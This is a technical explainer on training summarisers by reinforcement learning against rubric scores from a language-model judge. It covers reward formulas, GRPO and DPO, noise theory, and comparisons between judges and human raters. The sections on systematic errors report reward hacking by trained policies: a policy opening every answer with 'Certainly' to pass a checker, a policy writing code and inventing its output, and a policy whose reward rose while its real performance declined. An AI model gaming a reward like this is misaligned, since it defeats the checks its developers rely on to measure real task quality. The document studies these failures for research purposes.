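# Training summarisers on rubric scores from a language-model judge: design, calibration and failure modes

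## How a rubric score becomes a training reward

Automatic summarisation shortens a text, such as a news article or a meeting transcript, while keeping what matters. Most current summarisers are language models, and developers often train them in two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce summaries that people wrote. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, each summary gets a number called the reward, and training makes summaries with high rewards more probable. The summariser being trained is called the policy.

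The reward can come from another language model, the judge. A developer gives the judge a source text, a summary and a rubric (a set of written criteria), and the judge returns scores. This approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to rate the summaries by hand.

### What the judge replaces

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, based the reward on human preferences. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser against that model. Imitation alone was not enough, because its training objective penalises an invented fact no more than a badly chosen synonym. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, could not make up for this. It counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and it agreed with labellers about 57% of the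 time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, the same as chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

But human judgement is expensive. The Reddit comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, and more detailed ratings cost even more. Rating 2,025 summaries for *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cost more than $30,000, or about $15 each, according to *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the FeedSum dataset. The cost was high because of the amount of work involved. Three annotators checked each of 8,133 summary sentences for factual errors, and three vetted each of 2,673 candidate key facts. Annotators then judged 101,013 pairs of key fact and summary sentence, deciding whether the sentence conveyed the fact.

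Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than that, and it needs them during training because the model writes the texts to be rated as it trains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a set of training runs on medical questions and other open-ended tasks. Each run sampled 8 responses to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, for a total of 153,600 responses to score. Rating the same number of summaries by hand at $15 each would cost about $2.3 million, and training would stop at every step to wait for the annotators.

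Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Their judge was an off-the-shelf model tuned to follow written instructions but not to grade summaries. In the longer of their two procedures, the judge picks the better of two summaries, many thousands of times, and a separate reward model learns from those picks. That reward model becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes during training, because it learned from summaries the policy wrote beforehand. The shorter procedure, direct-RLAIF, has no separate reward model. The judge rates every new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the reward.

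### From a summary to a number

Developers who use a judge directly follow much the same steps. The summariser writes one or more summaries of a source. A program pastes the source and one summary into a prompt that contains the rubric, and the judge gives a feature score for each criterion. The program then combines the feature scores into a single reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the summariser.

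Rubrics for summaries mostly cover faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, complete if it includes the source's key facts, and concise if it leaves out the rest. A rubric needs all three because each is easy to satisfy alone. A single sentence supported by the source is faithful but may say almost nothing, and a copy of the whole source is faithful and complete but not concise.

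Song and colleagues give the three qualities exact definitions, which follow the human annotation scheme described above. Suppose a summary has a set of sentences $S$, of which $S_{\text{fact}}$ are factually correct, and the source has a set of key facts $K$, each a short sentence stating one important piece of information. Then:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{|S_{\text{fact}}|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary conveys}}{|K|}$$

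$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{summary sentences that convey a key fact}}{|S|}$$

One example is a radio transcript about a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. GPT-4-turbo's three-sentence summary had no factual errors, conveyed three of the five key facts, and had a key fact in every sentence. It therefore scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for completeness and 100% for conciseness. A summary by the smaller model Mistral-7B also scored 60% for completeness, but only 25% for faithfulness and 50% for conciseness. Among other errors, it placed an attack at the US embassy in Islamabad, which the transcript doesn't mention.

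These definitions count whole sentences, so they are cruder than they look. One wrong date makes an entire sentence unfaithful, and a rambling sentence counts as concise if it contains a key fact.

Computing the percentages takes a list of key facts and a check of every sentence. Song and colleagues also tried the simpler option of asking the judge for a rating, with one prompt per quality. The faithfulness prompt, which uses the word "consistency", asks for a rating of one summary on one metric. The scale runs from 1 to 5, but the prompt doesn't describe what separates a 3 from a 4. It defines a consistent summary as one that contains only statements that follow from the source. It then lists three steps (identify the main facts in the article, look for errors in the summary, assign a score) and ends with the source, the summary and a blank for the score.

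The simplest way to turn the three ratings into one reward is to rescale each rating $s$ from the 1–5 range to the 0–1 range, with $(s-1)/4$, and take the average. Song and colleagues also use a plain average as their composite score. Developers can instead weight the criteria, or fit the weights to human preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes another method, in which the judge receives the whole rubric at once and returns one overall score. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used this method in *Judging the Judges* (2026) to train a model on medical and scientific questions.

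Some rewards include a term that doesn't depend on the judge. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser to compress the running record that an AI agent keeps of its own work. A second model with fixed weights reconstructs hidden blocks of the record, and a judge scores each reconstruction for precision (how much of it is right) and recall (how much of the original it recovers). The summariser could raise those scores by keeping nearly everything, so the reward includes a penalty proportional to the summary's length.

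### What training does with the reward

A developer can use the reward without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the summariser writes n summaries of a source, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Because the summariser never changes, the program must repeat this process for every document. With n = 16 and a separate prompt for each of three criteria, one delivered summary takes 48 calls to the judge.

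Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does change the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to learn from pairs of outputs, one preferred ($y_w$) and one not ($y_l$), without a separate reward model. For a source $x$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

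Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, usually the model before DPO. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. Each update makes the preferred output more probable and the other less probable, with a larger step when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

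DPO uses judge scores only to select training pairs. Song and colleagues accepted a summary as "chosen" if its composite score was at least 4 out of 5, or 80%, and paired it with a "rejected" summary of the same document that scored at least one point, or 20 percentage points, lower. The two summaries of the Zardari transcript average 87% and 45%, so they make a valid pair. Their gap of 42 percentage points counts no more in training than a gap of 20 would.

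Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt, whose average reward serves as the expectation. Output $i$, with reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

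$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{SD}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Many versions add a small constant to the denominator, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, do in their survey of errors in automatic rewards; it prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an output more probable and a negative one makes it less so. One rule caps how much credit a single update can earn by moving a probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model.

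Every token (a word or a piece of one) in an output receives the same advantage. If a summary with one false sentence has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of the false sentence along with the true ones.

### Four summaries of one source

Suppose a summariser writes four summaries of the same article, and the judge rates each from 1 to 5 on the three qualities. Each summary's reward is the average of its three ratings, rescaled.

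| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | −1.73 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | +0.58 |

For A, the ratings rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.75. The mean of the four rewards is 0.729 and their standard deviation is 0.036. A is 0.021 above the mean, and 0.021 divided by 0.036 is 0.58. C is 0.0625 below the mean, which gives −1.73. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it computes a standard deviation would give +0.5 and −1.5.)

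D's faithfulness rating of 2 means that it misstates the source, yet GRPO reinforces it exactly as much as A, which the judge found fully faithful. D's top ratings for completeness and conciseness offset its low rating for faithfulness. C, which is also fully faithful but wordy, is the only summary that training discourages. The judge's ratings may all be correct, but averaging them hides which criteria scored low. Three ratings from 1 to 5 can form 125 patterns but only 13 different totals, and ten patterns share the reward 0.75. D's pattern has the lowest faithfulness rating of those ten.

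Rubrics made of pass-or-fail criteria have the same property. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note that adding up points can give responses with quite different verdicts the same reward under GRPO. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a policy that, in medical consultation, misses the one decision that matters and makes up the lost points with advice nobody requested.

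C's penalty is also out of proportion to its shortfall. C scored one rating point below the others on one criterion, which lowered its reward by 0.083. If C had been nonsense with a reward of 0, and the others had stayed at 0.75, its advantage would still have been −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Whenever one output in a group scores below the rest and the rest tie, its advantage is −√(G − 1), however small the gap. With eight outputs, a common group size, that is −2.65.

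*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias in GRPO and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. C's advantage would then be −0.0625 and the others' +0.021. C still counts three times as much as each of the others in the group, so the change does not help D. It does change the group's weight relative to other documents' groups, so that a near-tie no longer counts as much as a group with one good summary and three bad ones. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that standard GRPO gives the least weight to prompts on which the policy succeeds half the time, and increasingly more as its success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

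Of these four summaries, A, B and D each average 4 out of 5, and C averages 3.67. Best-of-n therefore rules out C, and if it breaks the three-way tie at random, it returns the unfaithful summary one time in three. DPO gets no training pair from this article under the pairing rule above, because A, B and D qualify as chosen but C scores too close to them to serve as the rejected summary.

A group of outputs contributes no reward signal to a GRPO update only when all its rewards are equal. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025) notes that such groups became more common during training on mathematics problems, as the model got every attempt right on more prompts, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. It discards prompts whose outputs are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

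When answers are simply right or wrong, tied outputs are at least equally good by the measure in use. A tied rubric average doesn't guarantee this, because two summaries can have the same average while differing on every criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore includes a design requirement that rewards vary within a group whenever the answers differ in quality.

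Finer scores make exact ties rarer. Liu and colleagues get them by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely rating. But GRPO magnifies even tiny differences. Rewards of 0.751, 0.750, 0.750 and 0.749 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of two thousandths can produce a full-sized update whether it reflects quality or chance. Whole-number ratings can instead hide real differences in quality. If the judge had given C a 3 for conciseness instead of a 2, all four rewards would have been 0.75, and GRPO would have had no training signal from the article, even though one of the summaries misstates it.

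## Theory and noise tests: what errors in the score do to training

The four summaries above caused trouble even if every rating was correct. Real judges also make mistakes, and the effect on training depends heavily on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. A simple model splits a judge's score for a summary into three parts:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the summary's true quality. The systematic error $b$ depends on some property of the text, so it is the same every time the judge scores that summary. For example, a judge that overrates long summaries has a positive $b$ for each long one. The random error $\varepsilon$ averages zero but changes from one scoring to the next, by an amount that repeat-scoring studies measure. Averaging $k$ scorings divides the variance of $\varepsilon$ by $k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

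### Selecting the best of 16

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow normal distributions across the summaries of one source. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 therefore picks a summary whose score is 1.77 standard deviations above the average score. Only part of that lead is quality, in proportion to quality's share of the variance in scores, so the average gain in true quality is

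$$1.77 \times \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part of the score. If the error varies as much as the quality does, the score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 times that of quality. Selection then raises the score by 2.50 and true quality by 1.25, both in standard deviations of quality. The other 1.25 is error, because the program chose the summary partly for being overrated.

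| Error (total variance equal to quality's) | Scorings averaged | Rise in score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect judge) | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Any mix | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| All random | 4 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Half random, half systematic | 4 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| All systematic | 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Averaging four scorings recovers most of the loss caused by random error but none of the loss caused by systematic error, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. When the error is equal parts random and systematic, the gain cannot exceed 1.44, however many scorings are averaged.

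Assuming independence is optimistic. If the property that the judge overrates tends to come with poor quality, selecting on the score can lower true quality. Suppose $b$ has twice the standard deviation of $q$ and a correlation of −0.6 with it. Best-of-16 selection then raises the score by 2.85 but lowers true quality by 0.22.

In a large GRPO group, a summary's expected advantage is roughly $(q + b)$ divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with $q$ and $b$ measured from the group's average. Random error averages to zero, so it doesn't change the numerator, but it increases the denominator. If quality and random error have equal variances, a summary one standard deviation better than its group earns an expected advantage of 0.71 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

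Systematic error, $b$, stays in the numerator. A summary earns as much credit for a point of $b$ as for a point of $q$, so the policy can learn to write more of whatever produces $b$, but it can't learn to make random errors fall in its favour.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Most tests of this theory use pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics or code, where researchers can compute the correct verdict and then corrupt it. Let $r$ be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and flip each verdict with probability $e$. The expected reward is then

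$$(1-e)\,r + e\,(1-r) = e + (1-2e)\,r$$

The constant $e$ is the same for every output, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. The expected difference between a good output and a bad one shrinks from 1 to $1-2e$. The expected gradient (the direction and size of the update, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) shrinks by the same factor, which is 0.8 when 10% of scores are flipped, 0.4 at 30% and 0 at 50%.

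Real judges seldom err equally in both directions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, allow for a false-positive rate $\rho_0$ (bad outputs that pass) and a false-negative rate $\rho_1$ (good outputs that fail). The factor becomes $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. If a developer knows both rates, a corrected reward restores the right average:

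$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the judge's verdict. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A good output passes 80% of the time, which averages to 1, and a bad one passes 10% of the time, which averages to 0. The price is more variable rewards, and it grows as the denominator approaches zero.

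Cai and colleagues also offer a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It weights the update by $\rho_1$ for a pass and $\rho_1 - 1$ for a fail, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then zero for good outputs and −0.7 for bad ones. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel either correction, because it undoes any shift or stretch of two-valued rewards, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected numbers directly in the update in place of the normalised advantages.

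In their mathematics trials at those error rates, both corrections brought results close to those of training with clean rewards. They also tried errors that depended on the answer's format. The false positive rate was 20% for every format, while the false negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, accuracy rose to 31.2% and 31.9%.

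*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with uncorrected random errors as a competition between good and bad outputs. The outcome depends on the sign of $J$, the rate at which good outputs pass minus the rate at which bad ones do, which equals $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. If $J$ is positive, good outputs eventually take over and the errors affect only how fast; if it is negative, bad outputs take over. In the paper's trials on Python programming, training switched from learning to unlearning at $J = 0$, as the model predicted.

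The claim that training eventually overcomes noise assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that with a fixed penalty, noise lowers the level that training finally reaches, because it weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. In their trials with existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated from data, correcting for the noise improved results by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

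### Trials with random flips

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using unit tests to supply the correct verdicts. In the main runs, each flip inverted the verdicts for all 16 programs written for a problem, and flips were drawn afresh each time a problem came up.

| Whole-group flip rate | Average test score late in training |
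|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. The loss at 20% flips is 0.6 points, but with four runs and 90 test problems, the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. In a small check on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, there was also no visible loss at 30% flips.

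Flipping whole groups at a rate of 10% barely changed the final score, which was 0.883 compared with 0.884 for clean rewards. Flipping the verdicts of individual programs at the same rate gave 0.863, and flipping individual test results gave 0.852. All three kinds of noise give the same expected reward, so the difference must come from what happens inside a group.

Inverting every verdict in a group reverses every advantage, so on average the update keeps the right direction at $1-2e$ of its strength. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, inverting the group makes them all fail, so their scores still tie and GRPO makes no update. Flipping just one of those 16 verdicts gives that correct program an advantage of −3.87. A judge that scores each summary in a separate call makes its random errors one summary at a time, so the less forgiving results, from flipping individual verdicts, are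 probably the better guide for summarisers.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compares selection and training directly by using the same corrupted checker for best-of-32 and for GRPO, on school mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection kept 57% of the gain available from a perfect checker, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. At 30%, selection kept 14% and training kept 61% and 83%, though the training results were measured partway through and on a different set of questions.

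Selection suffers because errors accumulate among the candidates that pass. Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in 20, and 10% of the checker's verdicts are flipped. Then 4.5% of the model's answers are right and pass, while 9.5% are wrong and pass, so a random choice among the passing answers is right about a third of the time. With a perfect checker and 32 answers, selection would succeed about 80% of the time. In training, the scoring errors are spread over thousands of outputs and largely cancel.

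Hou also argues that GRPO's normalisation removes the factor $1-2e$ exactly, which would be true if every reward shrank by the same factor, but flipped rewards are still 0 or 1 and their standard deviation doesn't shrink. When half the outputs are correct, 10% flips cut the expected gap in advantage between good and bad outputs from 2 to 1.6. A better explanation is the averaging combined with Adam, the optimiser in these runs, which adjusts for the overall size of gradients.

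Models also differ in how well they tolerate random flips. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics trial in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Gupta and Joshi also report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the runs by El Mansouri and colleagues, which lacked GRPO's usual cap on updates. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test.

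### Whether errors within a group are independent

The argument from averaging assumes that the judge's errors on the outputs in a group are unrelated. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, checked this for rule-based mathematics checkers, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. Eight answers with that correlation carry about as much independent information about the error as

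$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

answers. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers containing square roots, which fits the idea that answers to one question share a form that the checker handles badly. Some questions are also simply harder to check, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes.

Some shared errors are harmless. If a judge rates every summary of a technical article one point too low, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group average. A checker that rejects every correct answer because of its notation does more harm, because the whole group fails and the policy learns nothing from those answers. A larger group doesn't average out either error. Xin's figures come from mathematics checkers, so they can't be used to estimate how strongly a rubric judge's errors cluster.

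### Trials with errors that persist

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead of the verdict. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions, using wrong answers the model had produced earlier as the key. Unlike a random flip, a wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right in the data from earlier work, which had reported that training on such keys did little harm.

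With those removed, training on wrong keys alone scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Across five benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. The forward correction by Cai and colleagues didn't help with 50% wrong keys, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Zhu and Kang found similar damage from natural mistakes. Of 600 sampled training examples for writing database queries, 62% had errors, and correcting them raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

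The "good enough" and "destructive" results differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Wrong answer keys on 10% of questions lowered scores less than randomly flipping 10% of individual verdicts did on code, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. At 50%, Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500, while random flips on code left the policy, on average, below its starting score. A 50% flip rate makes every verdict uninformative, whereas wrong keys on half the questions still leave every verdict on the other half correct.

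The kind of error does matter, though. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated its effect in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by holding the task fixed. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, using a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw per run. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts mostly delayed learning. Consistent false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers in a common format, also mostly delayed it, because the policy learned to avoid the format. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

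Consistent false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted any answer near the right one, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, and improvement stalled. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and did mostly sound arithmetic, but it stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the accepted word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

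Egashira and colleagues attribute the contrast to the average quality of the outputs that contain each trigger. Outputs with Python code tended to be wrong, so rewarding them trained the policy to produce wrong outputs. This is an example, in training, of the negative correlation between $b$ and $q$ described above. A trigger's frequency before training also matters, because training can only reinforce a trigger that the policy already sometimes produces.

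The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how good the trained policy would be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy.

The distinction between random and systematic error explains most of the disagreement. Fresh random flips average out over repeated samples, but with a wrong answer key, repeated sampling reinforces the same errors. Systematic errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak unit tests that consistently passed some faulty programs. The rewards were inflated, but training did not increase the share of faulty programs that passed in any of three model families, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed. A systematic false positive is most dangerous when the policy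 can easily produce more of whatever triggers it.

### Trials with rubric judges

All the trials so far used mathematics, code, database queries or multiple-choice questions, with corrupted or rule-based checks. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the kind of judge that would score summaries. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, they trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with language-model judges marking each rubric criterion as met or not met. They added no artificial noise, so the errors in the reward were the judges' own, both random and systematic. Three stronger models served as reference judges.

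A judge's agreement with the reference judges only partly predicted how well a policy trained on its scores would perform. Agreement was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly credited and wrongly rejected criteria. GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 than the much more expensive Grok 4.20, yet on the full medical test the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 when trained with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20. Training with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open-weight model, gave a score of 0.45. Averaged over all tasks, training with Gemma came within one point of training with the best judge tested, and its grading cost was about 1% of the reference judges'.

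Training with LFM2 24B, a cheap judge with an F1 of 0.54 on the harder medical questions, also left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its untrained score. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes a similar case on code, where two language models predicted whether each unit test would pass. The policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked early at 0.704 and then declined while its reward rose. The smaller judge recognised more than 90% of the tests that the programs passed, but its weakness was passing programs that failed. Each judge was used in only one training run.

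Results from two judges on the harder medical questions give the clearest warning against relying on an agreement figure. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma 4 26B trained a policy as good as the one trained by Gemma 4 31B, which had an F1 of 0.83. Qwen3 8B graded outputs from a policy that had started as a copy of itself, and that policy ended up worse than before training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues don't identify the cause, but judges with similar error rates can evidently have very different effects on the policies they train.

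## Comparisons with human ratings: rubric wording and separate criteria

Agreement with human ratings is an imperfect guide to how well a judge will work as a reward, but it is the easiest evidence to get because it requires no training run. Researchers have the judge rate summaries that people have already rated, then compute how closely the two sets of ratings agree. They can then change one part of the judge's set-up at a time and see whether agreement rises.

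### Agreement per summary and per system

Spearman's correlation is the usual measure of agreement between the judge and human raters. It is 1 if their rankings match, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Per-summary agreement is calculated from rankings of individual summaries. For per-system agreement, each summariser's scores are first averaged over all documents, and the summarisers are then ranked by those averages.

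A judge's correlation with human ratings can be much lower per summary than per system. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested G-Eval, a method that prompts GPT-4 for ratings from 1 to 5, on 2,500 news summaries from 25 systems. Its correlation with human completeness scores was 0.295 per summary and 0.908 per system. Each system's average covers 100 summaries, so most of the errors on individual summaries cancel out.

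That is good enough for ranking summarisers by their average scores. But best-of-n and GRPO compare single summaries, so per-summary agreement matters more for a reward. Even the per-summary figure probably overstates how well the judge would do in GRPO, because it pools summaries of different documents by different systems. A GRPO group contains several summaries of one document by one model, which are harder to tell apart.

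Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with ratings by three experts and five crowd workers. They combined the human ratings into one quality estimate per summary and did the same with the models' ratings. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.371. The correlation rose to 0.408 when they kept only the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, and to 0.688 when they also left out the crowd workers.

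### Four judge set-ups

For FeedSum, Song and colleagues compared four set-ups, each differing from the previous one in one respect. The human scores came from UniSumEval, which covers nine summarisers. Each score was the average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

| Judge | What it returns | Per summary | Per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | One overall rating, 1–5 | 0.358 | 0.800 |
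| Llama3-70B | One overall rating, 1–5 | 0.470 | 0.833 |
| Llama3-70B | Three ratings, 1–5 | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Llama3-70B | Checks of sentences and key facts | 0.649 | 0.983 |

A larger judge added 0.11 to per-summary agreement, separate ratings added 0.12, and replacing the ratings with checks added 0.06. Per-system agreement didn't follow the same pattern, and it fell slightly when one rating was split into three. But per-system agreement is a coarse measure with only nine systems. A value of 0.983 means that the judge swapped two neighbouring systems and ranked the rest as people did.

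The prompt for the overall rating uses the word "quality" without defining it, so some of the rise from 0.470 to 0.589 comes from telling the judge what the human raters had measured. The raters also checked sentences and key facts, which gives the fourth set-up an advantage over any judge that returns ratings.

FeedSum contains summaries by 13 models, three of them older and smaller than the rest. When Song and colleagues paired good summaries with worse ones for training, 81% of the summaries rejected on the three ratings came from those three models, compared with 31% of those rejected on the checks. Much of what the rating-based judge detected was the difference between old and new summarisers, which doesn't help in a GRPO group, where one model writes every summary.

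### Checking sentences and key facts

The checks in the fourth set-up come from *FineSurE* and work as follows:

1. People write a list of the source's key facts, or a model extracts up to 16 from a reference summary (one that a person wrote of the same document). Each key fact mentions at most two or three people, places or other entities.
2. The judge reads the source and the summary. For each summary sentence, it writes a one-sentence reason and then chooses one of nine categories: "no error", seven named kinds of error, such as a wrong entity or information missing from the source, or "other error".
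3. In a separate call, the judge reads the summary and the key facts, but not the source. For each key fact, it answers whether the fact follows from the summary and, if so, gives the numbers of the relevant sentences.
4. A program counts the answers and computes the three percentages defined earlier.

The judge never has to choose a score. The effect on the wording of a criterion is easiest to see with completeness:

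| | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | How fully does the summary include the source's key information? | Does each key fact on this list follow from the summary? |
| Answer | One rating from 1 to 5 | Yes or no for each fact, with sentence numbers |
| What the judge must decide | Which information is key, whether it is there, and how much an omission costs | Whether it is there |
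| Result for one news summary | 2 out of 5 | 7 out of 10 |

The last row is an example from *FineSurE*. Human annotators found eight of the ten key facts in that summary.

Checking helped most with completeness, where its per-summary correlation with human scores was 0.677, against 0.295 for G-Eval. That comparison is a little unfair to G-Eval, because its coherence rating was used in place of a completeness rating, but versions of G-Eval reworded to ask about completeness and conciseness also did worse than checking. For faithfulness, on a different set of news summaries, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.839 and 0.834.

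Checking faithfulness sentence by sentence also shows where the errors are. GPT-4-turbo distinguished sentences with errors from those without at a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), but it named the right kind of error only 42% of the time. A reward that penalised some kinds of error more heavily than others would therefore often apply the wrong penalty.

The method also depends on a good list of key facts. When a model extracted them, the correlation for completeness fell from 0.677 to 0.546. In FeedSum, one of the five key facts for the Zardari transcript, taken from the human-written summary, is that officials describe the visit as private. The transcript given to the summarisers doesn't mention this, so no faithful summary could score above 80% for completeness. Using that key fact in a reward would reward the summariser for inventing a detail that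 happened to match it.

### Instructions, examples and reasoning

Changing the wording of a prompt, but not the kind of decision the judge makes, has had smaller effects. Lee and colleagues tested this by having PaLM 2 L choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The short instructions essentially asked which summary was better, and the detailed ones resembled the guidelines that human annotators receive. In some versions, the judge also saw worked examples or explained its reasoning before choosing. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

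| Instructions | No examples | Two examples | Reasoning first, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 76.3% | 78.0% |

Detailed instructions and reasoning each helped a little. Adding examples didn't help, and adding eight to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%. A poor choice of examples probably wasn't the cause, since Lee and colleagues tried ten different single examples with the short instructions and none did better than using none. They suggest that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

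All the no-example versions are within 2 points of each other. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smallest differences may be chance. The choice of judge mattered much more. On the same kind of task, agreement was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, and 73.8% and 62.7% for two smaller ones.

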